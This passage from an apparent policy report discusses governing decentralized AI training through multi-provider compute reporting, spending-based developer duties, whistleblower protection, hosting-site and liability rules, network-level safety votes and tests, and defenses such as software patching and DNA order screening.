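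A single cloud provider cannot measure a training run that is split among several providers. Suppose a developer divides a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, equally among ten cloud companies, and each company reports any customer that reaches half the threshold. Each company sees only 10²⁴ FLOP, so none of them reports the developer. If all ten had to report customers that use more than 10²³ FLOP to a common office, the office could add up the figures. It would also have to compare the names of the customers' owners, because a developer could rent through ten shell companies.

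Traffic between providers is a second clue, because machines training the same model must exchange updates. Kryś and colleagues suggest monitoring how much data a group of chips sends and to which internet addresses. But INTELLECT-1's machines synchronized only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could vary the timing to disguise the pattern. In July 2025, Kryś and colleagues judged that work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with this risk.

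Customers may object that a shared office would learn their commercial plans. Reporting only identities and chip-hours would reveal less, though a rival could still learn a lot from a leak. A developer could also move to a country without such rules. But foreign providers still need new chips, so exporters could make customer checks a condition of sale, much as the American rule on remote access already ties future supplies to a license. These checks would not help with chips that a developer owns.

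Identity checks could also make restrictions on finished models more targeted. If Anthropic had known its users' nationalities in June 2026, it could have kept two models available to some users instead of switching them off for everyone. But a provider would have to collect this information from millions of innocent users before any emergency, which is a considerable loss of privacy.

### Duties on developers and their staff

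Regulators could focus less on individual training runs and more on overseeing the companies responsible for them. California already applies some duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Lawmakers could go further and cover any company that spends more than a set amount on AI development in a year, whatever the size of its largest run. This would cover companies that rely on distillation, post-training or many separate sites. It would also cover models a company never released, such as the prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

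A spending rule can support assessment and restriction without anyone inspecting a data center, but it needs a company. It would also miss cheap projects. At the price that Heim and Koessler estimated for 2024, Covenant-72B's training compute would have cost about

$7 million × (4.8 × 10²³ ÷ 10²⁵) ≈ $340,000

which is far below any sensible threshold for large developers. The threshold spares small firms the paperwork, but for the same reason it would exempt several laboratories that jointly trained a small model on unpublished pathogen data. Separate rules for such data would address that danger without burdening every startup.

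Whistleblowers can reveal things that don't show up in satellite images or billing records, such as a company ignoring its own test results. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The protections focus on employees who work on critical safety risks, so an engineer who notices something by accident may not qualify.

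Larger secret projects are more exposed to whistleblowing. If each of 200 people has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting a hidden training run, the chance of at least one report is 98 percent. With ten people, it is 18 percent. People in the same company may share the same loyalties or fears, so the real chances could be lower. Contributors to a volunteer network usually aren't employees, so a law protecting only employees would not shield them from lawsuits or lost earnings.

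Companies worry that protected reports will reveal trade secrets or stop useful work over a misunderstanding. A confidential channel to officials with enough technical knowledge to judge a report would reduce both risks. It would not help much in a country whose government supports the secret project.

### Duties on websites, and liability

Websites that distribute models could also restrict access to them. A hosting site could withhold a powerful new model until its developer supplied the results of a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. It could also remove versions modified for criminal use. A duty to do this would fall on a known company, so it would work even if volunteers around the world had trained the model.

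A hosting site could recognize an exact copy of a banned file by its fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing a single weight produces a different code, so this would stop only careless uploaders. People could also bypass the site by sharing files directly. A trillion-weight model with each weight rounded to 4 bits takes up 500 GB, which downloads in little more than two hours at 500 Mbps. Duties on hosting sites can therefore only delay a model's spread and keep it away from casual users.

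Testing every upload would be too expensive for a small site. Lawmakers could limit the testing requirement to models above a certain size or capability and make the developer pay for the tests. Altered versions of models are harder to handle, because someone can upload hundreds of them for almost nothing. A site could test the most popular ones and respond to reports about the others.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, gives developers a financial reason to do the four jobs but does none of them directly. A court can apply it without knowing where the chips were, but a victim has to show who was responsible. That is hard when an attacker used an altered private copy, and harder when seventy participants trained the original. Holding each participant responsible for all the damage might deter everyone with money to lose without affecting anonymous participants.

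It would make more sense to hold responsible whoever chose the data, controlled the merging of updates or decided to publish the weights. For Covenant-72B, that would mostly be Covenant AI. A startup could not pay for a catastrophe, though, so lawmakers might require insurance for projects above a certain risk. Small developers would then have to pay premiums before they had caused any harm, and insurers have little experience on which to base a fair price.

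### Rules built into a network

Decentralized networks already check contributions. Covenant-72B uses a validator, and BeeNet uses audits. Long's scheme relies on deposits and occasional recalculation, and he would add large rewards for checkers who find false work. Without the rewards, checkers who see only honest work would have little reason to keep looking. The deposits favor larger participants, however, because contributors need money for them as well as chips.

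Recalculating a contribution can show whether the participant did the assigned work, but not whether the result is safe. It could support safety if the organizers first removed hazardous material from the assigned data, such as text on dangerous biology, as in *Deep Ignorance*. Recalculation could then catch anyone who trained on that material anyway. But the checker has to tolerate small discrepancies between chips, and a patient attacker might hide harmful changes within that tolerance. More exact checks would close this gap but would also make the no-off problem worse.

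Scheduled tests would address danger more directly. A network could test a saved copy of the model each time its total training compute grew by a quarter, and pause if the model passed an agreed level of hacking or biology skill. Between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, that would take ten tests. An attempt on a cyber range costs at most $85 in AISI's comparison, so ten attempts in each of the ten tests would cost up to $8,500, while training would cost roughly $7 million. The full cost of testing would be higher, because testers would have to post-train a copy of the half-trained model before it could act as an agent, and experts would have to build the tests.

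The network would have to pause training early, because participants in a run like Covenant-72B already hold the weights and could continue without it. It would have to set its limit well below the level at which the model became dangerous, or use a method that prevents participants from collecting a complete copy of the weights.

The network's software could stop a training run after each test unless a quorum, the minimum number of participants who must agree, approved continuing. This would reverse the no-off problem, because the run would end by default. A second vote could decide whether to publish the weights. The rules should let a small minority halt the run even after a quorum has approved it.

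Software alone cannot enforce the vote on people who hold the weights and can change the program. Chips built to train only with the necessary signatures could enforce it, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no prototype of such a system. Its designers would have to decide who chooses the voters, who guards their keys and what happens when a voter doesn't respond. Participants might also vote to continue because their income depends on it, so the quorum should include people with no stake in the model.

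The published accounts of INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and BeeNet describe checks for faults, poor work or cheating. None describes a test for dangerous capabilities that could halt training, or a vote to withhold weights for safety reasons. The closest they come to a safety measure is protection against sabotage, such as Covenant-72B's limit on unusually large updates. Networks have had little reason to go further while their models were years behind the best ones. Safety rules would be easier to add now than after a network has a valuable model, when a pause would cost every participant money.

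### Preparing for wide access

Some capabilities will spread whatever regulators do, so societies also need defenses that limit the harm people can do with them. These defenses work whether an attacker uses a stolen account, a private copy or a network with no owner, though they do none of the four jobs of oversight. Kryś and colleagues call for more research on such defenses. They think governments may not need to intervene in decentralized AI if it stays well behind the frontier and defenses become good enough.

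Defenders against hacking have until open-weight models catch up with closed ones to fix software flaws. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in hospital software one month after the model's release, the software's maker publishes a fix a month later, and hospitals take another six months to install it. They finish in month eight, after an open-weight model four to seven months behind has made the same skill freely available. Finding the flaw faster would save at most a month. Governments could do more by paying for staff to install fixes and by disconnecting old machines from the internet if nobody can update them.

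The objection to strengthening defenses is cost, because defenders must protect thousands of systems while an attacker needs only one opening. Many small organizations will never keep up with security fixes. Software makers could reduce the burden by installing fixes automatically, and regulators could begin with hospitals, power grids and water systems. The same fixes keep out ordinary criminals, so the money would not be wasted even if AI-assisted attacks turned out to be rarer than expected.

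In biology, a person with dangerous instructions still needs physical materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering. Many suppliers already screen orders, but a buyer can look for one that doesn't, or divide a dangerous sequence among several companies so that none receives enough to recognize it. DNA suppliers therefore need to share information for much the same reason as cloud companies.

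Screening has other gaps. AI may help someone design a sequence that works like a known toxin but looks different, so screening software would have to predict what a sequence does as well as compare its letters. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA in-house, and these would need similar checks. Researchers may object to delays and to revealing confidential work. Automatic screening could clear ordinary orders quickly and leave human reviewers with the few it flags, although small suppliers would probably need a shared public service to afford it.

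These measures have to be in place before a dangerous biological capability becomes freely available. A few months' warning is too short to design a screening law, negotiate it with other countries and equip every supplier. Governments can set up the system before the warning comes, then use those months to update the list of sequences, alert laboratories and begin work on treatments.
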